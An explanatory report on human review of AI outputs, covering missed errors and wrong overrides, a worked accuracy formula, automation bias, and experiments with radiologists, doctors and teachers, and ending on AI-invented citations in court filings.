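# Human Review of AI-Assisted Decisions: Missed Errors, Wrong Overrides and Interface Design

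## What is a human reviewer supposed to do, and how can the review fail?

Human review means that a person checks what an AI system has recommended, produced or flagged, before the output takes effect or soon after. For example, software marks a suspicious region on a CT scan of a patient's head and gives a probability that the brain is bleeding. A radiologist looks at the same images, with the software's mark visible, and signs a report that agrees or disagrees with the software. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses this example and lists a missed bleed, a late diagnosis and an unnecessary intervention as things that can go wrong.

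Courts, police forces, insurers, robotaxi operators and software companies have similar arrangements, and legislators rely on them. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems to reduce the risks that remain after technical safeguards. The European Data Protection Supervisor, or EDPS (2025), calls human involvement "effective" only if it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". Gaube and colleagues similarly ask whether oversight makes harm less likely and less severe. They warn that a badly designed arrangement can make someone responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

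Suppose that the truth about the scan eventually comes out. One of four things has then happened:

- The software was right and the radiologist accepted its output.
- The software was wrong and the radiologist corrected it.
- The software was wrong and the radiologist let the output through. This is a missed error.
- The software was right and the radiologist replaced its answer with a worse one. This is a wrong override.

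Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, base their whole account of AI-assisted decisions on these four outcomes. Other researchers use the terms over-reliance and under-reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as accepting incorrect AI advice and rejecting correct advice. A reviewer can avoid all wrong overrides by approving everything, or all missed errors by rejecting everything, but either policy does nothing to prevent the other failure.

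### Approving, editing, monitoring and handling exceptions

The word "review" covers several different jobs, and a person who does one of them well may do another badly.

The radiologist must look at each case and approve the report before it goes out. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this having a person "in the loop". Approval requires a fresh judgement every time, and how fresh it can be depends partly on when the reviewer sees the software's advice. Schoeffer and colleagues distinguish a concurrent arrangement, in which the person sees the case and the recommendation together, from a sequential one, in which the person decides alone before seeing the recommendation. Many workplaces never collect that independent first decision, so nobody there knows what the reviewer would have concluded without the software. The sequential arrangement also carries a risk,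 because people can become attached to their first guess.

When a language model drafts a summary of a case file or an analysis of evidence and a person corrects it, the review is harder to describe as a yes or a no. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, contrasts this with checking a narrow tool, which gives a score or a category and whose makers have measured its accuracy on a well-defined task. A general-purpose model does the analysis itself, so a reviewer can spot an error only by already knowing the right analysis or by working it out again. The paper concludes that organisations cannot get both the full time saving and the full protection of human judgement. That seems right for work where checking takes about as long as doing. It is less convincing where checking is quick, as when a programmer runs a test on a piece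 of code or a lawyer looks up a citation. Even then, omissions are hard to catch because the missing facts do not appear in the draft.

In monitoring, the system acts and the person watches, ready to step in. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls this being "on the loop". People increasingly supervise AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task over many steps, in this way. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes arrangements in which a user can review and steer the agent's actions while it works. The monitor needs to notice trouble in time and to have a control that still works once trouble has started. A person "over the loop" is further removed, setting objectives and looking only at aggregate performance. One person in this role can cover many decisions but learns late about harm to any individual.

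Exception handling gives people only the cases that the system finds doubtful. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, formalise it with two thresholds on the model's confidence score. A bank's fraud screen might clear every payment that scores below 0.2, block every payment above 0.9 and send the rest to staff. Reviewing only hard cases is tiring, but it puts staff time where the model is least sure. In their simulations, Muric and Minton also found regions where sending more cases to people brought very little benefit. Staff cannot catch the model's confident errors, because those cases never reach them.

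Real jobs combine these roles. The radiologist who approves reports may also notice that the software keeps flagging the same harmless artefact and tell the hospital's safety officer, who monitors the system over weeks. A robotaxi's remote assistant handles an exception when the vehicle sends a help request, and may then have to watch the vehicle for a while.

### When review raises accuracy and when it lowers it

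For a yes-or-no decision, three numbers determine how often the final answer is right. The AI's accuracy, *a*, is the share of its outputs that are correct. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects. The wrong-override rate, *w*, is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer changes.

The AI is right in a share *a* of cases, and the reviewer leaves a fraction 1 − *w* of those alone. That yields *a*(1 − *w*) correct decisions. The AI is wrong in the remaining 1 − *a*, and the reviewer repairs a fraction *c* of those, which adds (1 − *a*)*c*. So:

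final accuracy = *a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Without review, accuracy would be *a*. Subtracting *a* from the formula leaves (1 − *a*)*c* − *aw*, which is the errors repaired minus the errors introduced. Review therefore raises accuracy only if (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *aw*.

Suppose a reviewer catches 40% of wrong outputs and wrongly changes 3% of correct ones. These figures are invented, but such a reviewer sounds useful because they are more than thirteen times as likely to change a wrong output as a correct one. Suppose this reviewer checks the outputs of two different systems, each handling 10,000 cases.

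| Out of 10,000 cases | AI that is 95% accurate | AI that is 80% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Right output accepted | 9,215 | 7,760 |
| Right output changed (wrong override) | 285 | 240 |
| Wrong output corrected | 200 | 800 |
| Wrong output accepted (missed error) | 300 | 1,200 |
| Final accuracy | 94.15% | 85.6% |

With the weaker system, the reviewer corrects 800 errors and introduces 240, raising accuracy from 80% to 85.6%. With the stronger system, the same reviewer, working at the same catch and wrong-override rates, corrects 200 errors and introduces 285, lowering accuracy from 95% to 94.15%. The stronger system produces nineteen correct outputs for every wrong one, so review improves accuracy only if the catch rate is more than nineteen times the wrong-override rate. The weaker system produces four correct outputs for every wrong one, so the catch rate only has to be more than four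 times the wrong-override rate. This reviewer's ratio is about thirteen, so review raises accuracy with the weaker system and lowers it with the stronger one. The break-even point is an AI accuracy of *c*/(*c* + *w*), or about 93%, where *c* is the catch rate and *w* is the wrong-override rate.

An organisation that only counted overrides would not notice a problem. Behind the 95% system, the reviewer changes 485 outputs in 10,000, almost as many as the 500 that are wrong, but nearly three in five of those changes are mistakes. Schoeffer and colleagues give a smaller example, in which an AI is right in seven cases out of ten and a person accepts seven of its ten outputs. Final accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 100%, depending on which seven the person accepts. If the person cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones and accepts 70% of each, the expected accuracy is 58%, which is lower than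 the AI's own 70%. They prove that, for any AI that beats chance, a reviewer with no ability to discriminate can at best match the AI on average, and only by accepting everything. They also derive a limit on how often a reviewer can disagree without lowering accuracy. Behind a 95% system, anyone who changes more than one output in ten must lower accuracy, because at most one in twenty was wrong and so most of the changes are mistakes.

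Telling reviewers to be more suspicious does not solve this problem. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity, how well a person can detect errors, from response bias, how readily the person reports an error on given evidence. An instruction to be suspicious mostly changes response bias, so the catch rate and the wrong-override rate rise together. For a person whose sensitivity has not changed, the standard model predicts roughly that if the catch rate rises from 40% to 50%, the wrong-override rate rises from 3% to 5%. With those changes, accuracy after review rises from 85.6% to 86% for the 80% system but falls from 94.15% to 92.75% for the 95% system.

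The examples assume that reviewers perform the same however accurate the AI is, but real reviewers' performance changes. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that as a system improves, its remaining errors become rarer, and human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often. Reviewers would therefore probably catch a smaller share of the 95% system's errors than of the 80% system's, which makes the case for routine review of very accurate systems weaker than the table suggests. But reviewers may also make fewer wrong overrides if they come to trust the better system, which would strengthen that case. Experiments are needed to measure the size of both effects.

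A human reviewer can improve an AI system's decisions even if the reviewer is less accurate overall. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) records a basic doubt about this practice, which is that developers often build these systems to decide better than human experts, so it is odd to ask the less accurate party to correct the more accurate one. Review can still help if the reviewer has information or skill that the system lacks and can tell when to use it. For example, a radiologist who would score below the software working alone can raise the joint accuracy by catching its mistakes when the patient's notes mention an old operation whose traces look like a bleed on the scan.

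Accuracy also gives every error equal weight, which few organisations would do. Review of the 95% system is still worthwhile if correcting an error prevents more than about 1.4 times the harm that a wrong override causes (285 divided by 200). A hospital might accept that exchange if the software's errors were mostly missed bleeds and the radiologist's were mostly false alarms that a second scan cleared up. It should refuse if the radiologist's wrong overrides were dismissals of real bleeds. Accuracy doesn't reflect the number of decisions either. *Flow-by-Flow* notes that if AI tools triple the number of applications reaching a review agency while better screening halves its error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half.

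### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias makes reviewers more likely to miss errors. It is the tendency to go along with an automated system's output, or with its failure to flag a problem, despite evidence against it. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement, makes wrong overrides more likely. Researchers identified the two tendencies in separate lines of work, both of which began before modern AI.

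The study of automation bias began with control rooms and cockpits. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) looked at industrial plants where a computer ran the process and an operator stood by. Designers leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, usually watching the computer and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that people are badly placed to do either. Studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Requiring a written log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Skills also fade without practice, so the operator who must take over in an emergency is no longer experienced. The company installed the computer because it did the job better than the operator, so the operator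 lacks a good standard for judging its decisions, a task Bainbridge called impossible.

The same paper briefly describes the opposite failure. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual.

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and its neglect or underuse "disuse". They traced disuse largely to false alarms, which multiply when designers set an alarm without considering how rare the condition is. If one case in a thousand is dangerous and the alarm goes off in 5% of the safe ones, there will be about fifty false alarms for every real one, and people will reasonably start to ignore it. In *Trust in Automation* (2004), Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after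 its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. They illustrate disuse with paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

Researchers distinguish two errors in automation bias. A person makes an error of commission by following a wrong instruction from the system without checking it, or despite other evidence. A person makes an error of omission by failing to act because the system raised no alarm. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on work with the psychologist Kathleen Mosier, describes an experiment that produced both. Eighty students flew simulated flights, tracking a target while responding to gauges and map markers. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended actions. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail and that the other instruments were always accurate. On six occasions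 the aid failed to announce an event, and students with the aid missed 2.44 of these events on average, against 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average. The group with the aid still got more right overall, about 89 responses in 100 against 84.

These students estimated the aid's reliability at about 81% when it was 94%, which does not fit the explanation that they trusted it too much. Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the term "over-reliance" for related reasons. It implies a cause, which leads people to respond with training and new procedures, and these do not address every way a person using an alerting system can miss something. Researchers also disagree about whether "automation complacency" is separate from automation bias or largely the same thing. Romeo and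 Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, use the terms interchangeably. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, sort the causes by whether they arise with the user, in the technical design, or in the organisation's rules and training. This is more useful for fixing problems, since the screen or the staffing may contribute as much to a missed error as the reviewer's attitude.

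The idea of algorithm aversion comes from a separate literature on forecasting. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared human and statistical predictions of outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations, and showed that the statistical methods did better. Later work by Robyn Dawes and others supported this finding, and a 2000 meta-analysis of 136 studies found that algorithms outperformed humans by 10% on average. People still preferred human forecasts. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) named this preference and suggested that it arises because people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake.

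Their participants chose between two forecasters for a whole series of predictions, whereas a radiologist decides case by case. A radiologist can also override a correct output without disliking algorithms, by misreading the scan or trusting their own judgment too much. The same radiologist may show both tendencies, accepting the software's lack of a flag on a normal-looking scan without checking further and, an hour later, dismissing a correct flag because the last three were false.

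## How often do reviewers miss an AI system's errors in experiments?

In experiments with doctors, the share of AI errors that reviewers caught has ranged from about a fifth to about three-fifths. To know which AI outputs are wrong, researchers use cases with a settled answer. They either plant errors among the AI's recommendations or choose cases that a real system got wrong.

### An AI that gradually fails

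In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to listen to recorded heart sounds and classify each as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. Thirty were practising physicians, mostly residents, and 18 were final-year medical students. They first read that the AI had reached 96% accuracy in validation tests. Each then classified 40 recordings in four blocks of ten, with half of each block abnormal.

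The researchers had edited the AI's recommendations so that nine of the ten were right in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the fourth. In the fourth block they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something had broken. Participants had to notice the errors and the mismatched pictures for themselves.

Half the participants, the AI-first group, saw the AI's answer before the recording played. The AI-second group listened to the recording and gave their own answer, then saw the AI's answer and could revise theirs. Making people answer first is a form of cognitive forcing, and the researchers expected it to help.

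Averaged over both groups, final accuracy fell from 81.45% in the first block to 58.33% in the fourth. In the second and third blocks, it was higher than the AI's own accuracy of 60% and 50%. But from the second block on, people were on average less accurate with the AI's advice than the AI-second group was before seeing it. That group's unaided answers did not get significantly worse over the four blocks, so harder recordings cannot explain the fall.

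In the fourth block the AI's accuracy, *a*, is zero, so final accuracy in the formula equals the catch rate. Participants corrected 58.3% of the wrong recommendations and missed the other 41.7%. That is a poor result on a yes-or-no question, because tossing a coin would correct 50% on average. The AI-first group corrected 64.6%. The AI-second group corrected 52.1%, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance.

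In the first block *a* is 0.9, so 0.8145 = 0.9(1 − *w*) + 0.1*c*. The catch rate *c* is unknown, but the wrong-override rate *w* must be between 9.5%, if participants caught none of the wrong recommendations, and 20.6%, if they caught all of them. Accepting every recommendation would have given them 90% accuracy, so they changed too many answers while the AI was working. The same participants changed too few answers after it failed.

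The AI-second group's low score in the fourth block surprised the researchers, but it is weak evidence that answering first does harm. Although the two groups' results diverged significantly across the four blocks, the gap in the fourth block alone was little more than one recording in ten, and individual scores varied widely. A rough test on the reported averages for that block falls short of the usual threshold for significance. It is safer to conclude that answering first did not help.

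All 48 participants had just seen ten wrong recommendations in a row, but few realised that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked afterwards for general observations, six participants (12.5%) mentioned this, three from each group. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% said its reliability had dropped.

### Doubting oneself before doubting the AI

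Schlicker and colleagues also asked participants to rate, on five-point scales, their confidence in each classification and, after every fifth recording, their trust in the system. Over the whole session, confidence fell from 3.39 to 3.04 and trust from 3.40 to 3.03. Although only the AI had got worse, the AI-second group's confidence in their unaided answers had dropped significantly by the third block, while their trust in the AI did not drop significantly until the fourth.

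The researchers present this as an exploratory finding and suspect that the advertised 96% accuracy contributed to it. A rough calculation shows how this could happen to a sensible person. Suppose a physician is right about 80% of heart sounds unaided, believes the AI is right about 96% of them, and assumes that their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. The physician expects to be wrong while the AI is right in 0.20 × 0.96, or 19.2%, of all cases, and expects the reverse in 0.80 × 0.04, or 3.2%. On those beliefs, the physician should defer to the AI in six out of seven disagreements.

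The number of disagreements should alert this physician to a problem. They expect about two in every ten recordings, but would see about four in the second block, five in the third and eight in the fourth. Keeping count would show them that the 96% figure cannot be right. But if they settle each disagreement separately and never learn who was correct, they can keep deferring to the AI and conclude that they are bad at interpreting heart sounds.

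Other work suggests that descriptions of a system affect how closely people check it. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) cites earlier experiments with software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Inaccurate marks led people to miss more cancers, and how many more depended partly on what the experimenters had told them about the software. An accuracy figure on an instruction sheet is therefore part of the review's design. The figure also describes the system at the time of the validation test, so it helps reviewers little if the system has since broken.

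### Wrong flags and missing flags

The best-known earlier measurement comes from breast imaging. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image was shown with a category supposedly suggested by an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

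| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong (catch rate) | Overall accuracy with 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column applies the accuracy formula to the published rates. The suggestions were right 70% of the time, and only the very experienced radiologists did better, and only slightly. All three groups changed about a fifth of the correct suggestions, but experience more than doubled the catch rate. This suggests that experienced radiologists were better at spotting errors, not just more suspicious of the suggestions.

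These figures compare mammograms that had right suggestions with those that had wrong ones. They don't show how many of the 12 the radiologists would have rated correctly without a suggestion, so some of the gap could come from differences between the images.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the UK's national breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, examine 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later, the readers examined the same cases with a commercial AI product while a camera tracked their eyes. The researchers had chosen the cases so that the AI missed a cancer in 14 and raised a false alarm in another 14.

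On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they worked with the AI. The AI left no mark on these cancers and the readers took that as reassurance, which is an error of omission. On the normal mammograms that the AI wrongly flagged, the readers did better with the AI, correctly clearing 39% compared with 21% on their own. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes one of these mammograms. Six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area on it unaided, but only two did so when the screen showed AI marks with scores of 35 and 10 out of 100, possibly because the low scores reassured them.

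The readers may also have become less inclined to recall anyone in the second round, which would reduce both detected cancers and false alarms. Everyone read without AI first, so the design can't fully separate the AI's influence from such a shift. But the shift is unlikely to explain everything, because detection fell so much for the cancers the AI missed.

The eye-tracking results are suggestive, but the difference is small. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. A 6% drop in the fixation rate could hardly produce a 32-point drop in detection by itself, so some readers probably looked at the cancer and dismissed it. *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* (Pesapane, 2026), a breast radiologist's opinion piece, treats the eye-tracking data as the explanation for the missed cancers, which seems too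 strong.

False flags misled less experienced reviewers more than experienced ones in one experiment. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, had nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without commercial software that marks aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. The software marked a false aneurysm in ten of the scans. Without the software, the three least experienced radiologists rated the falsely marked spots "certainly" free of aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings. With it, they did so in only 7 of 30, and they recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times instead of nine. The three most experienced radiologists gave the "certainly" free rating in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the software.

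The same software raised the least experienced readers' detection of real aneurysms from 69% to 100%, so taking it away from them would also do harm. Kim and colleagues noted that many of the nine readers assumed the manufacturer had tuned the product to find nearly every aneurysm, and worried little about any it might miss. Readers who assume this will treat an unmarked scan as normal, as the British mammogram readers seem to have done.

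*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) reports the fullest set of rates. Four radiologists reviewed mammograms of 220 women after a first reader, either a commercial AI or another radiologist, had marked them. Across 1,760 reviews of single breasts, the first reader was wrong in 446, and the reviewers corrected 213 of those, a catch rate of 48%. They caught 49% of the false alarms and 38% of the missed cancers. The first reader was right in the other 1,314 reviews, and the reviewers changed 68 of those to a wrong answer, a wrong-override rate of 5%.

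These totals combine human and AI first readers. Review raised accuracy from about 75% to 83%. If the same two rates held, review would stop raising accuracy once the first reader was more than about 90% accurate.

| Experiment | Wrong outputs | Catch rate | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schlicker and colleagues | Wrong "normal" or "abnormal" label, all ten in a block | 58% | 50% by guessing |
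| Dratsch and colleagues | Wrong BI-RADS category | 20% to 46%, rising with experience | About 80% correct when the suggestion was right |
| Taib and colleagues | Cancer that the AI did not mark | 39% | 71% for the same readers without AI |
| Sossavi and colleagues | Wrong first reading, by AI or human | 48% | None |

Averaging these figures would make little sense because the experiments differ in how hard the cases were and in how many answers reviewers could choose from. A random guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no question and much less often on a scale with several categories.

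### When the evidence arrives with every patient

The doctors classifying heart sounds had to find errors from the recordings alone. Reviewers might catch more errors if they could see how their decisions turned out. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments, with 105 and 118 doctors. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classed half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and then immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

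In one experiment, the drug worked equally well for everybody, and 70% of patients who received it recovered, compared with 20% of those who did not. The doctors gave it to 89% of the patients labeled "highly sensitive" and 56% of those labeled "barely sensitive". Going without the drug lowered a patient's chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, so the false label led to about five fewer recoveries among each doctor's 30 "barely sensitive" patients.

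In the other experiment the drug was useless, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Doctors still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the "barely sensitive" ones. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100. The right answer was zero for both groups, but the average ratings were 67.6 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the "barely sensitive" ones.

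Following an AI's label can keep a doctor from seeing evidence that the label is wrong. A doctor who treats 27 of 30 "highly sensitive" patients leaves only three untreated, too few to show how many would have recovered without the drug. Recoveries among the treated patients then look like proof that the drug works, a mistake psychologists call a causal illusion. Consistent with this, doctors who gave the useless drug more often also tended to rate it more highly. To discover the error, a doctor would have had to go against the label often enough to compare treated and untreated patients, and few people do this when they have no reason to suspect the label.

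The doctors knew nothing about the disease, nobody had told them whether the AI was experimental or well tested, and medical training teaches people to respect established classification systems. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the label may therefore have been reasonable. They find the effectiveness ratings harder to excuse, because every doctor had seen the outcomes of 60 decisions. In the experiment with the working drug, however, the doctors were partly right. The true effectiveness was 50, and they put it at 51 for the "barely sensitive" patients and 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" ones.

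The doctors' general attitude to AI had no measurable effect on which patients they treated, and neither did how reliable they thought this system was. Both measures were self-reported, but the result still counts against the idea that missed errors come mainly from doctors who are enthusiastic about AI.

### The same wrong advice from a colleague

Part of what looks like deference to AI may be deference to any second opinion. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) separated the two by changing only the stated source of a suggested mark. In the experiment, 1,339 Greek teachers saw a piece of student work with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. Some were told that the mark came from a colleague, and others that it came from an AI grading system. A checklist showed which of the answer's five parts were right, so teachers could work out the fair mark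 with simple arithmetic. In one version the suggested mark was too harsh, because the student had four parts right and deserved 8. In the other it was too lenient, because the student had one part right and deserved 2. The teachers then gave their own mark, and their error was its distance from the fair mark, which was three points if they kept the suggested 5.

In the harsh version, teachers' marks were on average 1.39 points from the fair mark when they believed a colleague had suggested the 5, and 1.59 points away when they believed an AI had, a raw difference of about 14%. After adjusting for differences between teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label added 0.30 points to this distance, or 22% of the distance under the colleague label. In the lenient version, the averages were about 1.9 points for a colleague and 1.8 for an AI, and the difference was not statistically significant.

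So teachers were more willing to let an unfairly harsh mark stand if it seemed to come from an AI. One press account, Parker's *Humans Monitoring AI* (2026), reports the reverse, that teachers stepped in more when they thought a machine had been harsh. Another, Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026), which quotes one of the researchers, reports the finding correctly.

The paper's explanation for this is less convincing. The researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates which beliefs explain an effect, and attributed much of the difference to teachers seeing the harsh AI as more competent than the harsh colleague. Yet teachers rated the AI as less able than the human grader in both versions. The researchers collected those ratings after the teachers had given their marks, and they call the analysis suggestive.

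The label also mattered much less than the suggested mark may have. Even when the 5 came from a colleague and the right answers were ticked, teachers' final marks were well short of the fair mark. This could be due to anchoring, in which a first number or answer influences a later judgement even when the person has everything needed to ignore it. Every teacher saw a suggested mark, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap was due to anchoring and how much to disagreement about what four parts out of five are worth.

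Anchoring was not the main cause of the missed errors with heart sounds, since people who saw the AI's answer first did no worse than those who answered first. Answering first removes the anchor, but people still have to decide whether to believe themselves or the AI when the two disagree.

Other comparisons of AI and human advice give different results. *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez's (2026) review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an earlier experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. In the double-reading study by Sossavi and colleagues, radiologists reviewed the AI's readings more critically. With the correctness of the first reading held equal, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after an AI reading as after another radiologist's. Telling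 reviewers the source of the first reading raised the share of corrections from 13.6% to 19.1%.

What the reviewers knew may explain the difference. Those radiologists had read a one-page summary of the AI's performance and common failures, and many of its false alarms were harmless calcium deposits that a specialist can recognise. They corrected 63% of the false alarms on large deposits but only 21% of those on benign masses. The Greek teachers knew nothing about their AI grader beyond its label. Reviewers who know where a system tends to fail can be more suspicious of its output in those cases, which is more useful than being suspicious of AI in general.

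### How much depends on the reviewer

Reviewers' skill at the particular task matters more than their years in the profession. In the mammogram and aneurysm experiments, experienced specialists resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners. Schlicker and colleagues found no such effect with heart sounds, but only 11 of their 48 participants were experienced physicians, and they came from many specialties.

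General knowledge about AI doesn't seem to be enough either. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six written cases with suggestions from a language model. Some of them received suggestions with serious errors planted in three of the cases, and they reasoned less accurately than the others. Everyone had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. Among the Greek teachers, the AI label had a clear effect on those who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, and no clear effect on the older or less confident. The differences between these groups are uncertain, but they don't support the idea that people who are comfortable with technology will be the best reviewers.

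When police software proposes a match between two photographs, a person decides whether to accept it, and people's ability to recognise faces can vary widely. Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of face recognition ability and race*, compared six face-recognition systems with the judgements of nearly 4,000 people, who also took a standard test of how well they tell faces apart. High scorers agreed with the algorithms about which faces look alike much more than low scorers did. University of Notre Dame's *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?* (2026) puts the difference at 15% or more, depending on the system. Agreement also sometimes changed with the race of the faces, in ways that differed between systems.

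In CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026), Dobolyi, of the University of Colorado, says that an average person may be no better than a given model, and that organisations need to measure how good each person is at the task. That advice is sound, but the study measured agreement about how similar faces are and did not ask anyone to catch an algorithm's mistakes. Such agreement could make a reviewer better or worse at catching them. A skilled reviewer may recognise a false match that a weaker one would accept. But a reviewer who sees faces much as the software does may also be fooled by the same lookalikes, and would then confidently approve the false match.

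Reviewers seem to overlook the possibility that they and the AI will make the same mistake. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that professional radiologists treated their own reading and the AI's prediction as statistically independent. Both were based on the same image, so agreement between them was weaker confirmation than the radiologists assumed. The same radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight on average, so reviewers do not defer to AI in every setting. A radiologist can give the AI too little weight when it disagrees and still be too confident when both are wrong in the same way.

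### Simulated systems and unusually frequent errors

In several of these experiments, the researchers wrote or edited the recommendations themselves instead of using a working AI, and mistakes could not harm real patients or students. Sánchez argues that the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues shows that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how large the effect is in routine screening.

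Reviewers also missed errors in the studies by Taib, Kim and Sossavi and their colleagues, which all used commercial products, so simulation did not create the effect. Simulation may even make reviewers look better than they are. A researcher can plant an error on an easy case, where the evidence against it is plain, but a real system probably makes more of its mistakes on cases that are hard for people too. In the eye-tracking study, experienced readers working alone correctly cleared only 21% of the normal mammograms on which the AI raised false alarms.

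A more serious problem is that the AI suggestions in these experiments were wrong much more often than those of systems in clinical use. They were wrong for 12 of 40 test mammograms in the study by Dratsch and colleagues, 28 of 60 cases in the study by Taib and colleagues, and half of the heart-sound trials. Reviewers could catch a smaller share of errors in practice, because frequent errors give people more chances to become wary and rare ones are harder to spot. On the other hand, a doctor at work usually has the patient's history and earlier images, and knows that a mistake could hurt someone. These experiments can't establish which of these influences is stronger.

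High AI error rates in experiments also distort the balance of benefit and harm, because they leave few cases in which the AI can help. In another study, reported by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), 12 radiologists who read mammograms from 150 women detected cancer more accurately with AI support than without it. Pesapane cites a study, published in the same journal a week after the eye-tracking results, in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists.

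The largest test is MASAI, a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, whose results Sánchez summarises. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard reading by two radiologists, and it cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds were no more common with AI.

These results are compatible with a steep fall in the catch rate. If six in every 1,000 screened women have cancer and the AI misses 15% of those cancers, it misses about 0.9 per 1,000 women. If radiologists working with the AI find 39% of these instead of 71%, as in the eye-tracking study, they miss about 0.3 more cancers per 1,000 women. This is a rough figure from a small and deliberately difficult test set, but it is well below the 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 that AI-supported screening found in Sweden. A screening programme could therefore detect more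 cancers overall while its radiologists became much worse at finding the ones the AI misses, and it would have to count those cancers separately to discover this.

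## What has happened when nobody caught the error?

Outside the laboratory, uncaught AI errors have led lawyers to cite invented court decisions to judges and police to jail innocent people. Rules already called for a human check in both settings. A lawyer who files a document in an American federal court generally certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law behind it. Police policies often treat a facial-recognition match as a lead to investigate that cannot justify an arrest by itself. Several people usually had a chance to find the error, so these incidents also show how one person's check can depend on another's.

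### Invented citations in court filings

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions. Language models sometimes produce a normal-looking citation to a case that doesn't exist, or attribute invented words to a real judge. Lawyers call these errors hallucinations. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

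Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started a database of court cases involving AI hallucinations in April 2025. It had grown to 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, so an opponent's accusation isn't enough (*AI Hallucination Cases*). Some of the decisions he includes involve material that nobody confirmed was produced with AI.

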